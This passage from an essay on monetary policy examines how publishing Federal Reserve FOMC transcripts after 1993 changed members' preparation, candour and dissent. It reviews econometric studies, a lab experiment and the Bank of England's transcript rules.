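- y(i,t) is the behaviour of member i at meeting t, such as the number of questions asked.
- α(i) is the member's own usual level, so a naturally talkative member doesn't distort the comparison.
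- δ(t) is whatever raised or lowered the behaviour of all members at that meeting, including economic news and editing rules.
- FedExp(i,t) is the number of years the member has worked for the Federal Reserve, including years before joining the committee, and η is the effect of one more year before the change.
- D(t) is 0 before November 1993 and 1 from then on.
- φ is how much the effect of one more year of experience changed after 1993.
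- ε(i,t) is the part that the equation doesn't explain.

If φ is negative, newcomers did more of whatever is being measured, relative to veterans, after the change. The estimates of η are close to useless, because all members gain experience at the same rate and α and δ absorb nearly all of the variation in experience. One estimate, for example, implies that each extra year adds 1,492 words to a member's economic remarks. This problem doesn't affect the estimates of φ, which depend on whether the gap between newcomers and veterans widened or narrowed.

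Experience is an imperfect proxy for reputation. Blinder, who is not among the 19, had never worked at the Fed before he joined the Board, but he was already a well-known monetary economist. The term α(i) controls for a member's initial reputation only to the extent that this reputation affects behaviour equally before and after 1993, so it can't account for the possibility that a famous newcomer would react less to publicity than an obscure one.

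To make φ easier to read, the researchers convert it into a "rookie effect". They take two members 20 years apart in experience, which is roughly the distance between the two most common levels in their sample. For numbers in the economic discussion, φ is −0.21. The gap between the newcomer and the veteran therefore shifts by 0.21 × 20 = 4.2 numbers per meeting. Members had used 8.32 numbers on average before the change, and 4.2 divided by 8.32 gives a rookie effect of 50.5 percent. (The article's table of results has 48.1 percent, a small discrepancy that rounding alone doesn't explain.)

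| Change among newcomers relative to veterans | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words | +0.5% (n.s.) | +17.3% (n.s.) |
| Statements | −6.4% (n.s.) | −33.7% |
| Questions | −3.3% (n.s.) | −52.1% |
| Numbers | +48.1% | +77.8% |
| Time on topics about data | +24.3% | +5.6% (n.s.) |
| Concentration on a few topics | −4.7% (n.s.) | +8.9% |
| Similarity to the committee, dot product | −7.0% | +5.5% |
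| Similarity to the committee, Bhattacharyya | −1.4% | +0.4% (n.s.) |
| Predicted non-dissent | not measured | +3.5% |

The pattern broadly matches the predictions for discipline and conformity. In the economic discussion, newcomers quoted more figures and their subjects differed more from everyone else's. The committee as a whole covered more varied topics, as Hansen and colleagues say, but individual newcomers' remarks didn't become significantly broader, as the figure for concentration shows. In the policy discussion, newcomers spoke up less often, asked far fewer questions and kept to fewer subjects. The researchers suggest that central banks should publish prepared statements but protect free debate, as the Bank of England does.

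The evidence that newcomers sounded more like their colleagues in the policy discussion is weak. Only the dot product rose significantly, and it would also rise if newcomers narrowed their remarks to the subjects the committee discussed most, even if their overall mix of subjects became no more typical. This result may therefore largely repeat the finding about concentration.

Predicted non-dissent rose by 3.5 percent, or about three percentage points on a base of roughly 86 percent. Because most members agree most of the time, this small rise amounts to about a fifth of the dissent that the method would otherwise predict.

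The equation only compares newcomers with veterans, so this figure alone does not show that newcomers fell silent. Adding the average changes gives a rough idea of what each group did. The table below does this for members with ten years less or ten years more experience than average.

| Change after October 1993 | Ten years less than average | Ten years more than average |
|---|---|---|
| Statements in the policy discussion | −1.8 | −0.2 |
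| Numbers in the economic discussion | +5.8 | +1.6 |
| Predicted non-dissent | +0.5 points | −2.5 points |

Newcomers account for nearly all of the fall in statements and most of the rise in the use of numbers. But the change in predicted non-dissent seems to come mostly from veterans, who became readier to dissent, while newcomers hardly changed. This is only a rough calculation, because the average change includes the effects of the economy and is not clearly different from zero. Still, it fits the theory that people confident in their own ability become bolder in front of an audience. Hansen and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 2015 draft. The average member's topics moved away from Greenspan's after 1993, which they called "anti-herding", and newcomers moved closer to him relative to veterans.

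The effect on candour depends on which group changed its behaviour. The committee lost information if newcomers suppressed their doubts, but it may have gained some if veterans expressed more doubts than before, unless they were exaggerating to look independent.

### Editing, new members and a placebo date

Comparing newcomers with veterans removes any effect of editing that was the same for everyone. If staff deleted short interjections from all the later transcripts, δ(t) would absorb the change. Editing could still affect the comparison if newcomers, worried about their reputations, checked their transcripts more carefully than veterans did. Careful checking could fix a muddled number, but it is unlikely to explain why newcomers' questions fell by half relative to veterans'.

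New members are a bigger problem for a simple average than for this design. Hansen and colleagues left new governors such as Blinder and Yellen out of the main sample because their more academic backgrounds might have made the meetings more technical. When they included everyone, the rookie effect on numbers in the economic discussion was 52.7 percent, and controlling for how many of a member's colleagues had PhDs made no difference.

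Private talks with Greenspan could also distort the results, since governors had more of them, so the researchers repeated the analysis for the presidents alone, leaving out every governor except Greenspan. The relative fall in newcomers' statements in the policy discussion grew from 33.7 to 59.5 percent, and the fall in questions from 52.1 to 80.9 percent. Predicted non-dissent rose by 4.1 percent. Pre-meetings among governors therefore can't be the main reason for the thinner debate. The researchers suggest that presidents may have reacted more because they answer to their own boards and also face scrutiny from Congress. But among presidents alone, newcomers' economic remarks no longer differed significantly more from their colleagues'.

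This check doesn't show that governors were arguing openly. Calomiris (2020), who thinks members settle embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, notes that governors cast only 4 of the 76 dissenting votes from 1994 to 2013. His totals imply that they cast 204 of the 373 from 1957 to 1993. The Fed published votes by name throughout, so the transcripts don't obviously explain the drop, but the drop does suggest that governors were presenting a united front in the later period.

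The researchers also left out four members who, according to an internal Fed history, had learned of the transcripts earlier in 1993: Governors Angell and Mullins and presidents Melzer and Edward Boehne. Boehne had sounded surprised on the October conference call, but he said that many others had probably only just found out. Without these four, the effect on numbers fell to 38.2 percent and the effect on predicted non-dissent rose to 5.6 percent. Leaving out the unsettled year from July 1993 to July 1994 also changed little, except that newcomers' extra use of numbers in the policy discussion was no longer significant.

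Kevin Warsh, now the Fed's chair, suggested in 2014 that inexperience would matter only in a member's first six months. The researchers checked this by leaving out each member's first few meetings. The main effects remained, though most became somewhat smaller.

A placebo test is less reassuring. If newcomers and veterans were already drifting apart before 1993, that drift would wrongly appear in the estimates as an effect of the transcripts. To check for this, the researchers estimated the same equation on the meetings from January 1988 to October 1993, as if the change had happened in October 1990. There should have been no effect, but for numbers in the economic discussion they found a rookie effect of 47.5 percent, almost exactly the size of the one estimated for the actual change.

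That estimate is not statistically significant, and Hansen and colleagues may be right that it is consistent with noise. But its p-value implies a plausible range of roughly −30 to +125 percent, so the test can't exclude an earlier trend as large as the supposed effect. A larger sample that included all members from the period gave 38.4 percent, still not significant. The placebo estimates for statements and questions in the policy discussion were −18.7 and −24.3 percent, about half the size of the real estimates and also not significant.

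Other placebo results are more reassuring. The estimate for predicted non-dissent was almost zero, and the one for time spent on data topics had the opposite sign from the real effect. The only significant placebo result was for the number of words in the policy discussion, where the study reports no significant effect after 1993 anyway. An earlier trend probably doesn't explain all the results, but it could explain part of the increased use of numbers, which is the main evidence of better preparation.

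Numbers are also an indirect sign of preparation. A member who had studied the economy for weeks would probably quote more figures, but so would one who asked an assistant for a page of statistics to look studious. Time spent on data topics was supposed to be a second sign, but the rookie effect on that measure fell from 24.3 percent to 0.2 percent when the researchers used a different run of the same topic model.

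The result on dissent is fragile too. With Meade and Stasavage's own record of voiced dissent in place of the prediction from topics, the difference between newcomers and veterans was not significant, though it had the expected sign. With 70 topics instead of 40, the rookie effect on predicted non-dissent fell from 3.5 to 1.3 percent and was no longer significant. (The article's text calls the two magnitudes similar, which is generous.)

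The fall in newcomers' statements and questions is the most robust evidence that the policy discussion changed. It doesn't depend on the topic model, and the relative fall in statements stayed between 30 and 60 percent in every check. It shows that newcomers took part less, but it doesn't show that they hid their views, because a newcomer can put every real objection into one long prepared statement.

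These results come from only 19 people, whose experience was not randomly assigned. Those with many years at the Fed had often built careers inside it, while many of the newcomers came from outside. If the two groups reacted differently to the new style of meeting for reasons other than reputation, the equation can't separate those reasons from the effect of reputation.

### The influence score

Newcomers prepared more but debated less, so the committee could have learned either more or less from them. Hansen and colleagues reasoned that an informative speaker will get colleagues talking about the same things. Preparation should make newcomers more influential and conformity should make them less influential, so the change in their influence should indicate which effect was stronger.

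Their score resembles Google's PageRank, which ranks a web page highly if other highly ranked pages link to it. A member scores highly if other influential members later take up the same topics. The researchers first measure how similar each member's earlier topics are to each member's later topics. They then rescale these similarities so that, for each later speaker, the weights on all the earlier speakers add up to one.

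Suppose the committee consists of Greenspan, a newcomer and a veteran, with these weights:

| Earlier speaker | Echo in Greenspan's later remarks | Echo in the newcomer's | Echo in the veteran's | Total echo | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenspan | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.50 |
| Newcomer | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.28 |
| Veteran | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.22 |

Each person's score is the sum of the echoes in their row, with each echo multiplied by the score of the person echoing. For the newcomer, this is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.28 + 0.1 × 0.22, or about 0.28. The definition is circular, but only one set of scores that adds up to one satisfies it. (The scores are the eigenvector of the table of weights with eigenvalue one.) The newcomer and the veteran have the same total echo, but the newcomer scores higher because more of the newcomer's comes from Greenspan.

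The researchers calculated influence over two intervals. Within a meeting, they compared what a member said in the economic discussion with what everyone said in the policy discussion, using the four policy topics that the two parts share. Across meetings, they compared one policy discussion with the next, following Laurence Meyer's remark that arguments often had their effect a meeting later. They also calculated each member's influence on Greenspan alone, since he largely decided what the committee did.

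The ranges below cover the three similarity formulas. The last column repeats the exercise with the placebo date.

| Rise in newcomers' influence relative to veterans | After October 1993 | After the placebo date |
|---|---|---|
| Within a meeting, on the whole committee | 1.8 to 6.7% | 2.4 to 7.8% |
| Within a meeting, on Greenspan | 2.1 to 8.3% | 4.9 to 15.4% |
| Across meetings, on the whole committee | 0.8 to 5.5% | −1.1 to 0.3% |
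| Across meetings, on Greenspan | 1.6 to 12.4% | −1.9 to 3.9% |

Every estimate for the real date is positive. All six across meetings and four of the six within meetings are significant at the 10 percent level or better. None of the placebo estimates is significant. The researchers conclude from this that discipline mattered at least as much as conformity, but they add that this finding alone doesn't show that monetary policy improved.

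### Does an echo show that a speaker was informative?

Two people may talk about the same thing because one persuaded the other, or because both read the same news. Suppose a newcomer mentions weak retail sales in the economic discussion and Greenspan mentions them an hour later. He may have learned about them from her, or from the staff forecast both received days earlier. Newcomers who prepared more could get better at anticipating what the committee would discuss without telling it anything it didn't know.

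A member can also score well on across-meeting influence by conforming. The committee's main subjects change slowly, so a member who sticks to the usual ones today will probably resemble the committee at the next meeting. The score compares policy discussions from different meetings, and newcomers narrowed their remarks in these discussions after 1993. The largest rises in the score also come from using the dot product, which is higher for narrower remarks. Part of the apparent growth in influence may therefore be the conformity that this growth is supposed to outweigh.

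Greenspan's score strengthens this suspicion. Hansen and colleagues list across-meeting influence scores, based on the Bhattacharyya coefficient, for Greenspan and everyone who served under him. After they adjust for which meetings each member attended, Greenspan and Jerry Jordan tie for the lowest score, though the differences between members are small. Yet Meyer wrote that no view could prevail unless it swayed the chairman, so the score probably reflects how typical a member's subjects are more than the member's power to persuade.

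The within-meeting score is less open to this objection, because it starts from the economic discussion, where newcomers became less like their colleagues. But its placebo estimates are as large as the real ones. The across-meeting results do much better on the placebo test, though conformity could produce them. Neither set is convincing by itself, but because their weaknesses differ, together they give some support to the idea that newcomers became more informative.

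Even if they did, this wouldn't show that the committee as a whole knew more. The influence scores in each meeting add up to one, so one member's score can rise only if another's falls. Newcomers' scores would rise if they brought better information, but also if veterans began to bring worse information. The scores also can't measure how much a newcomer would have influenced Greenspan with an argument they decided not to make.

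A more direct test would be whether, after 1993, Greenspan and the others more often took up subjects that a newcomer had raised before anyone else, including the staff.

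## Did the committee decide better or worse?

A newcomer can gain influence without the Fed setting better interest rates. Less open dissent doesn't necessarily lead to worse rates either, because some objections are mistaken and others reach the chair in private. To judge the decisions, a researcher has to know what the right decision was. This is easy in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the problem. For the Fed, researchers have to infer the right decision from the records, and their answer depends a good deal on the method they use.

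### A committee with a known right answer

Fehrler and Hughes (2016), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, put 132 students in Zurich into groups of three, each with two voters and an observer. A coin toss selected a blue or a red jar, and the voters had to say which. The blue jar held 11 blue balls and 9 red ones, and the red jar held the reverse. About one voter in four was well informed and received a ball that matched the jar's colour. The others received a ball drawn at random from the jar, which matched only 55 percent of the time. Voters knew whether they were well informed, but not whether their partner was.

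The voters first told each other the colour of their ball, truthfully or not. They then chatted by computer for 90 seconds and voted. The group chose red if both voted for it, and blue otherwise. Finally, the observer learned the right answer and estimated how likely the voters were to be well informed. The voters' pay depended entirely on that estimate, and not directly on whether the group had decided correctly.

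The researchers varied how much the observer could see.

| What the observer saw | Wrong when the jar was blue | Wrong when the jar was red | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The group's decision | 28.3% | 25.8% | 27.0% |
| The decision and each vote | 15.5% | 46.1% | 30.8% |
| The decision, each vote and the discussion | 15.8% | 50.7% | 33.3% |

Two fully honest voters would still be wrong about 25 percent of the time, because often neither knows much. The closed groups came close to that error rate. Groups with a public discussion did worse overall, but the 6.3-point difference is only about 1.3 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. The effects for each colour are much clearer. Public groups made about twice as many mistakes when the jar was red and about half as many when it was blue.

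The pattern comes from voters' reluctance to change their minds in front of the observer. A well-informed voter never has a reason to switch, so anyone who switches looks poorly informed. If both voters stick to the ball they drew, they will often fail to produce the two votes that red requires, and the group ends up with blue by default. (Greenspan had worried about something similar when he described members trying out ideas and dropping them.)

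Voters also told each other less about how much they knew when their discussion was public. In closed groups, more than 90 percent said whether they were well informed, and almost all of them told the truth. In public groups, only half said whether they were. Four in five of those claimed to be well informed, and about half of these claims were false. A poorly informed voter therefore couldn't tell whether to defer to a partner who disagreed.

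The loss is easiest to see in groups where the jar was red, one voter knew it, and the other had drawn a blue ball. These groups had all the information they needed. Closed groups always got the answer right, while groups with published votes got it wrong 22.6 percent of the time and groups with a public discussion 44.8 percent of the time. People were still more honest than the theory predicted, since it implied that public groups would get every one of these cases wrong.

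The Fed already published each member's vote before 1993, so the second row of the table best matches the old regime, as Fehrler and Hughes point out. The overall error rate is only 2.5 points higher in the third row than in the second, a difference well within what chance could produce. Most of the change in errors came when the observer could first see the votes. By this comparison, publishing transcripts as well might have destroyed some information without making many more decisions wrong.

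Secret discussion protected the groups with published votes less than the researchers had expected. About a fifth of the well-informed voters in these groups lied to their partners about the colour of their ball. They may have seen their partners as rivals, since a correct vote is more impressive when fewer poorly informed people cast one.

The experiment leaves out much that matters at the Fed. FOMC members care about the economy as well as their reputations, and transcripts of their meetings are published only after five years. The students also had no way to prepare, so the experiment could not have detected a discipline effect.

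### Four decades of recommendations

Iaryczower and colleagues tried to measure accuracy at the Fed itself. They collected 5,570 policy recommendations that 102 members made at 347 meetings from 1970 to 2008. The recommendations differed from the committee's final decision 22 percent of the time, while only 7 percent of formal votes were dissents.

Before November 1993, governors' recommendations differed from the chair's by at least a quarter of a percentage point in 29 percent of cases. Afterwards the figure fell by about 10 points for governors and about 4 for presidents. (The estimate for presidents combines two regressions. The before-and-after regression alone implies a fall of just over 2 points.)

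The fall is weak evidence about the effect of publication, because the earlier period includes Paul Volcker's fight against inflation. The highest and lowest rates that members recommended at a meeting were 1.72 points apart on average under Volcker, and 0.21 under Greenspan. The contrast between governors and presidents is more useful, since both groups faced the same economy at every meeting.

A count of disagreements can't show who was right, so the researchers also built a model. In it, the economy is either in a boom, which calls for tighter policy, or in a recession, which calls for looser policy. Each member has some private evidence about which it is and recommends one of the two policies. Outsiders believe that a member might be an unbiased expert, who always knows the state of the economy and recommends the policy it calls for. Members who aren't such experts want outsiders to think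 they are.

A member who isn't an expert recommends tighter policy if:

P(boom) ≥ π + Δ × R

- P(boom) is how likely the member thinks a boom is, given the staff's forecasts and the member's own evidence.
- π is the threshold the member would use if nobody were judging. A member with a π below 0.5 leans towards higher rates.
- Δ is how much the member cares about reputation compared with the decision.
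- R is how much more likely outsiders would be to take the member for an expert after a call for looser policy than after a call for tighter policy.

The researchers can't observe any of these quantities directly. They estimate them in stages.

1. They infer how likely a boom was at each meeting from the staff's forecasts, other economic data and the pattern of members' recommendations.
2. They estimate how often members with a given background went wrong in each state. Few errors in either state suggest good information. Many errors in recessions and few in booms suggest a low threshold.
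3. They compare thresholds before and after publication. A threshold reflects both preference (π) and concern for reputation (Δ × R), and one regime alone can't separate them. But publication changes R by revealing each recommendation, so if π and Δ stayed the same, the change in the threshold shows how large Δ is.

By these estimates, governors typically leaned towards lower rates and presidents towards higher ones. Governors had better information and cared more about their reputations. Newcomers also cared more about their reputations, which supports Hansen and colleagues' use of inexperience as a sign of career concerns.

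### Looking like an unbiased expert

Suppose a president has a threshold of 0.40, meaning that in a closed meeting she calls for higher rates whenever she thinks a boom is at least 40 percent likely. Outsiders know she leans toward higher rates, so they learn little about her ability when she calls for them. If she calls for lower rates, they suspect she may be an expert who has seen a recession coming. With invented values of R = 0.02 and Δ = 5, her threshold in a published meeting rises to 0.40 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.50. If she thinks a boom is 45 percent likely, she will call for higher rates in a closed meeting and lower rates in a published one.

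The president hides her usual preference and so behaves more like an expert who has none, which is called mimicking. Members who lean towards lower rates move the other way. The researchers also found that members, particularly presidents, contradicted outsiders' expectations somewhat more often after publication, the opposite of pandering. But mimicking had a larger effect on behaviour.

Mimicking makes a member less candid because she bases her recommendation partly on how it will look and is unlikely to say so in the meeting. It may still improve her recommendation. The wish to look able can damage a decision or improve it, depending on what people hide. In the laboratory, people with this motive withheld information their group needed, while members in this model mostly hold back a bias.

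For the Fed, Iaryczower and colleagues estimate that publication raised the chance of a correct recommendation overall and in recessions, but lowered it in booms. A likely reason is that most participants are presidents, who usually lean towards higher rates. When they hide that preference, they recommend fewer unnecessary rate rises, but also fewer of the rises the economy needs.

Whether this is a net gain depends on how often each state occurs and how harmful each mistake is. Suppose publication raises accuracy from 80 to 86 percent in recessions and lowers it from 95 to 91 percent in booms. If the two states are equally common, average accuracy rises by one point. If booms make up 70 percent of meetings, it falls by one point. The researchers count both mistakes as equally bad, and they found that the model's recession state was more common in their data. Someone who fears inflation more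 than unemployment could accept all their estimates and still prefer closed meetings.

### What counts as correct

A "correct" recommendation is one that matches the state the model infers, partly from the recommendations themselves. Nobody checked the recommendations against later inflation or unemployment. If most members and the staff had misjudged the economy in the same way, as they may have during the inflation of the 1970s, the model would tend to count the shared mistake as correct and a lone objector as wrong.

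The model assumes that, given the state of the economy, members' recommendations are independent of one another. This assumption could bias the comparison in favour of publication. If publication made members echo Greenspan more often, their recommendations would agree more, and the model would probably count some of that agreement as better knowledge of the economy. Conformity, the harm examined in the earlier studies, could then appear in the results as a gain in accuracy.

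Having only two states is a smaller problem. Members were considering at most two staff proposals in 86 percent of cases, so sorting recommendations into tighter and looser usually loses little information. But it ignores the size of a disagreement, and some of the hardest decisions are about how far to move a rate when everyone agrees on the direction.

The assumption that preferences stayed the same is harder to defend over 38 years. The model allows them to vary with a member's career, sex, experience and position, but a governor appointed in 1995 had seen the inflation of the 1970s and its costs, unlike one with a similar career appointed in 1972. If that experience changed what governors wanted, the change could appear in the model as concern about reputation. The model also treats the years before 1976 as closed, although the Fed still published the Memorandum of Discussion then.

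Better recommendations also don't guarantee better decisions. If 11 members are each right 85 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority will be right more than 99 percent of the time, so publication could improve almost nothing. Real members' mistakes overlap, so the true figure is lower, but even without publication, a majority vote would cancel some of the opposing biases that mimicking conceals.

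The model assumes that the committee decides by majority, but the University of Texas article found that members other than the chair had only a weak effect on the final decision. If so, more accurate recommendations would help mainly by changing the chair's mind. It is hard to tell whether the majority or the chair decides, because the adopted rate also closely follows the committee's median recommendation. A chair who always proposed what most members wanted would look very powerful even if the majority decided.

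I trust the study's account of mimicking more than its conclusion about accuracy. Members' leanings became less distinct after 1993, as governors recommended relatively higher rates than before and presidents relatively lower ones. This shift appears in a plain regression that uses none of the model's assumptions.

### Governors, presidents and newcomers

In that regression, publication increased governors' agreement with the chair more than presidents'. Presidents even seem to have conformed less after publication, once the model removes the agreement that would arise without any concern for reputation. Yet when Hansen and colleagues studied only the presidents, newcomers' withdrawal from the policy discussion looked larger than it did with the governors included.

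The two findings can both be true. One compares the average president with the average governor, and the other compares new presidents with veteran presidents. If new presidents became quieter while veterans became bolder, the average president might hardly change. The studies also cover different years and measure different things. A new president could ask fewer questions and still recommend a different interest rate from Greenspan's.

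Either group's average is therefore a risky measure of lost candour. The governors' growing agreement looks like the larger effect, but they could also talk at the Monday Board meeting or in the chair's office, so they may have moved some of their arguments there. A new president who doesn't ask a question at the FOMC has fewer other chances to ask it. The committee could therefore have lost more from new presidents' silence, even though their average changed less.

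Presidents also seem to have started speaking to an audience in their own districts. Before 1993, unemployment in a president's district had no clear effect on whether the president disagreed with the chair, but afterwards it did. As district unemployment goes from 3 points below the national rate to 3.35 points above it, the estimated chance of disagreement falls from 29 percent to zero, and the interest rate the president recommends falls from 0.14 points above the adopted rate to 0.14 points below it.

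Iaryczower and colleagues simulated meetings with regional differences 50% larger. Members conformed less and made more errors when transcripts were published, but not when meetings were closed. Less conformity thus came with worse recommendations, the reverse of what critics of publication had feared. But in the model, members respond to local unemployment only out of concern for their reputations. If weak local hiring is an early sign of national trouble, some of these "errors" may have been useful warnings.

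The model also leaves out preparation, the main benefit Hansen and colleagues found. Both studies suggest a net gain from publication, Hansen and colleagues' because newcomers studied harder and the other because members hid their biases. Neither study tests the other's explanation, so they don't confirm each other.

### Do members still disagree?

If publication had ended real debate, later transcripts should contain little disagreement beyond the formal votes. In *Agree to Disagree*, Tsang and Yang (2025) looked for such disagreement in transcripts from 1976 to 2018. They trained a neural network to predict whether a voting member voted no by comparing the member's words with the chair's. Of all votes, 6.93 percent were no. The network gives each member a score from 0 to 1, and Tsang and Yang call a high score for someone who voted yes "hidden dissent".

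In May 1998, for example, two regional Fed presidents spoke in favor of tighter policy, knowing that the public would read their remarks in about five years. Cathy Minehan of the Boston Fed said that a strong economy and frothy financial markets called for it, but she voted to leave the rate alone. Alfred Broaddus of the Richmond Fed, who had no vote that day, said that he too would have preferred a small rise, and that if the committee was going to sit still, he hoped it would at least "sit uptight".

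The scores rise when inflation is rising or unemployment is low, whereas formal dissents show no clear link to either. The scores are also higher when the Fed's policy was further from one estimate of the best available policy. This suggests that members' spoken doubts were related to real problems, though it doesn't establish that the doubters were right.

The scores are better for comparing meetings than for counting dissenters. Tsang and Yang trained the network on equal numbers of yes and no votes, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean an even chance of a no vote. The network predicted 78 percent of votes correctly in a realistic sample, while always guessing yes would have been right about 93 percent of the time. It also detects hidden dissent only from what members said in meetings, so it would miss a member who kept every objection private.

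Ortiz and Rodrigo (2026), in *Reading the Room with AI*, applied the same index to the committee's minutes and tested whether it helped forecast economic growth over the following year. Adding the index to a model that already used 123 public data series reduced the forecasting error by 4.1 percent for 70 forecasts covering late 2008 to early 2026. Growth tended to be higher than the public data implied when hidden dissent was high, and lower when dissent was low. The committee's published growth projections and stated view of the risks did not have this effect.

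The disagreement that remained after 1993 had some value. Ortiz and Rodrigo also found that the 1993 reform halved the disagreement recorded in the minutes, with no detectable change in what that disagreement revealed about growth. But the present minutes replaced two older records that year, so some of the drop may come from how staff wrote up the meetings.

Scores based on the members' actual words in the transcripts did not improve the forecasts. The test is limited because the transcripts cover only 41 of the forecasts, but the result is still puzzling. If the information came from frank speech, the transcripts should be the best place to find it. Perhaps the staff who write the minutes filter out disagreements that don't matter.

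Members also seem to go on learning from one another. The study by Riboni and colleagues that found learning within meetings also found that members influenced one another from one meeting to the next. The emotional tone of their remarks strongly predicted dissent but had little effect on the policies they favoured.

Members often learn ways of interpreting facts that everyone already has. In *Policy by Committee*, Laarits, Matthies and colleagues (2025) used a language model to extract members' arguments from 365 meetings between 1976 and 2019, and found that 82 percent cited public sources. Members disagreed mainly because they held different beliefs about how the economy works, such as how strongly low unemployment pushes up inflation. *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, a study of FOMC discussions from 1966 to 1990, also found that such beliefs were central to members' preferences, so this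 kind of disagreement is older than the published transcripts.

The committee gave more weight to members whose forecasts had recently been accurate. A member whose forecasts were one standard deviation more accurate was 3 to 6 percentage points less likely to dissent, compared with an average dissent rate of 6.9 percent, and had more influence on the decision. In Laarits and colleagues' theory, a committee that works this way can outperform its best member if its members hold different views, the data can distinguish between those views, and members are willing to be persuaded. It can also overreact to a few months of unusual data. The researchers don't test whether publication improved or worsened any of this.

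Their findings complicate the case for mimicking. A president who always seems to want higher rates may be unbiased and simply believe that inflation responds quickly to low unemployment. If he drops that argument to look impartial, his recommendation may count as an improvement in the two-state model, but his colleagues won't hear a view that the next year's data might have supported.

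## What central banks publish, how late, and what each rule protects

Hansen and colleagues found that publishing transcripts encouraged preparation at the Fed but discouraged free debate. This suggests that a central bank could compromise by publishing its members' prepared remarks and keeping their open discussion private. The Bank of England has done roughly this since 2015, on the advice of Kevin Warsh, who now chairs the Fed. Other central banks try to protect debate by waiting longer to publish, leaving out names or publishing only a summary. There are sensible arguments for all these rules, but researchers have tested hardly any of them on a real committee.

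### The rules at four central banks

| | Soon after the meeting | Verbatim transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Votes by name on the day, and minutes after three weeks that seldom say who argued what | The whole meeting, after about five years |
| Bank of England | Votes by name and minutes on the day, with a paragraph on each member's views since November 2025 | Policy sessions only, after eight years |
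| Bank of Japan | Votes by name, and minutes later | After ten years |
| European Central Bank (ECB) | An account after about four weeks, without votes | None, though it releases confidential minutes after 30 years |

Warsh (2014) surveyed central banks in advanced economies for *Transparency and the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee* and found that only the Fed and the Bank of Japan published transcripts.

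The ECB reveals the least about individuals. Until 2015 it explained its decisions at press conferences and published no record of the discussion. The accounts it now publishes name the officials who give the opening presentations, but not the members who speak in the debate that follows. Most members of its council run national central banks and are supposed to set policy for the whole euro area, so a named vote could expose them to pressure at home. The Fed's record suggests this worry is reasonable. Once Reserve Bank presidents knew outsiders would read their remarks, unemployment in their own districts began to predict whether they disagreed with the chair.

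### Warsh's case for publishing half a meeting

In March 2014 the Bank of England told a parliamentary committee that it taped the meetings of its Monetary Policy Committee (MPC), the nine people who set the UK's interest rate. The Bank wiped the tapes after publishing the minutes. Mark Carney, then the Bank's governor, asked Warsh, who had sat on the FOMC from 2006 to 2011, to review the practice. The episode reminded Warsh strongly of October 1993. He listened to recordings of MPC meetings and interviewed everyone who had served on the committee since 2007.

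At the time, the MPC met over two days. On the first, members discussed puzzles in the economic data, tried out explanations and dropped the ones that failed. On the second, each member said which interest rate they wanted and why. Warsh found the first day informal and full of cross-talk, and the second orderly and almost formal.

Warsh described the difference as one between inquiry and advocacy, a distinction he took from the management researchers David Garvin and Michael Roberto. People engaged in inquiry share what they know, test their assumptions and welcome objections, while advocates have already chosen a position and select the facts that support it. Warsh thought good decisions depended mainly on inquiry, and that members would stop inquiring freely if the public could eventually read every word. Publishing the advocacy seemed much less risky to him, because members had nearly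 finished deliberating by then.

He therefore recommended that the Bank stop recording the first day and publish transcripts of the second after five to ten years, along with the staff papers members had received. To make up for the missing transcript, he recommended that the minutes cover the first day's debate in more detail, including the rival explanations and how much weight members gave each.

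The evidence for this advice was suggestive at best. Warsh believed transcripts had made FOMC debate less robust and more scripted, but he also blamed members' deference to the chair. He warned against assuming the Bank of England would react as the Fed had. According to LSE's *CSB Bank of England*, the review used Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey's research to resist calls for full transcription. But Warsh quotes her caution that the timing of the change at the Fed "does not readily fit" the 1993 decision.

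The Bank's tapes also suggest that scripts can develop without published transcripts. Members were already delivering set pieces on the second day, at a time when the Bank published no verbatim record. They still had an outside audience, because the minutes summarised their policy views two weeks later and Parliament questioned them about their votes. Even so, the set pieces make it harder to blame the FOMC's scripts on transcripts alone.

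The MPC accepted the recommendations and chose to publish transcripts after eight years. It also changed its timetable so that the minutes could come out with the decision (Bank of England, 2014). From August 2015, the open debate took place on a Thursday, a week before the announcement. The main policy discussion followed on the Monday and the vote on the Wednesday. The Bank transcribes the Monday and Wednesday sessions.

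The Bank of England published the first batch, *2015 Monetary Policy Committee documentation*, in January 2024. It has released another year of meetings each January since, and has now reached 2017. It makes only small cuts, for example to protect information it received in confidence.

### Does the public see only the performance?

Critics wanted a transcript of the whole meeting. An opinion article, City AM's *Why the Bank of England must stop deleting its historical records*, pointed out that the UK government had released the deliberations of its Falklands war cabinet after 30 years, and asked why interest rates should be more sensitive than a war. Under Warsh's rule, historians will never get a transcript of the first session. They have lost little, because the Bank used to wipe the tapes of both days. But the public gets a verbatim record of members' advocacy and only a summary of their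 inquiry.

The Bank of England's *Meetings of the Monetary Policy Committee August 2016* is one example of what central banks publish. In its record of the 1 August policy meeting, held weeks after the UK voted to leave the European Union, the opening contributions read like prepared statements. Kristin Forbes built hers around quotations from Martin Weale, who was attending his last policy discussion. Nemat Shafik compared the economy to a ship that a storm had kept out of port, and returned to the comparison in her conclusion.

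Ben Broadbent, a deputy governor, repeated a point he had made "last week" about why the Bank should combine several measures. He also quoted a colleague's phrase from that earlier session about leaving rate cuts "on the table", and asked how the committee could defend doing so. The earlier session has no transcript, so readers can't see how anyone responded to these points then.

Still, members did deliberate at the meeting. Broadbent wanted to cut the rate by 0.40 or 0.45 percentage points, but called this an indicative opinion and said he would listen to the others and compromise. Shafik wanted a cut of 0.45 points, to 0.05 percent. The committee then cut the rate by 0.25 points, to 0.25 percent, without a dissenting vote. The transcript therefore records a disagreement that the vote doesn't show, as the FOMC's transcripts often do.

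The statements may not have been candid. Warsh noticed that members on the second day used "sometimes selective" data to support their positions. A member can leave out an argument that persuaded her on Thursday if it doesn't suit the case she makes on Monday. The minutes may mention the argument without recording that it persuaded her.

Economists don't yet seem to have studied the released transcripts in any detail, perhaps because the first ones came out less than three years ago. They can't repeat the before-and-after comparison that made the Fed's transcripts so useful, because the Bank erased its earlier tapes. They could, however, compare newcomers with veterans, check whether the arguments in the minutes of the first session reappear in the transcripts of the second, or compare votes from before and after 2015.

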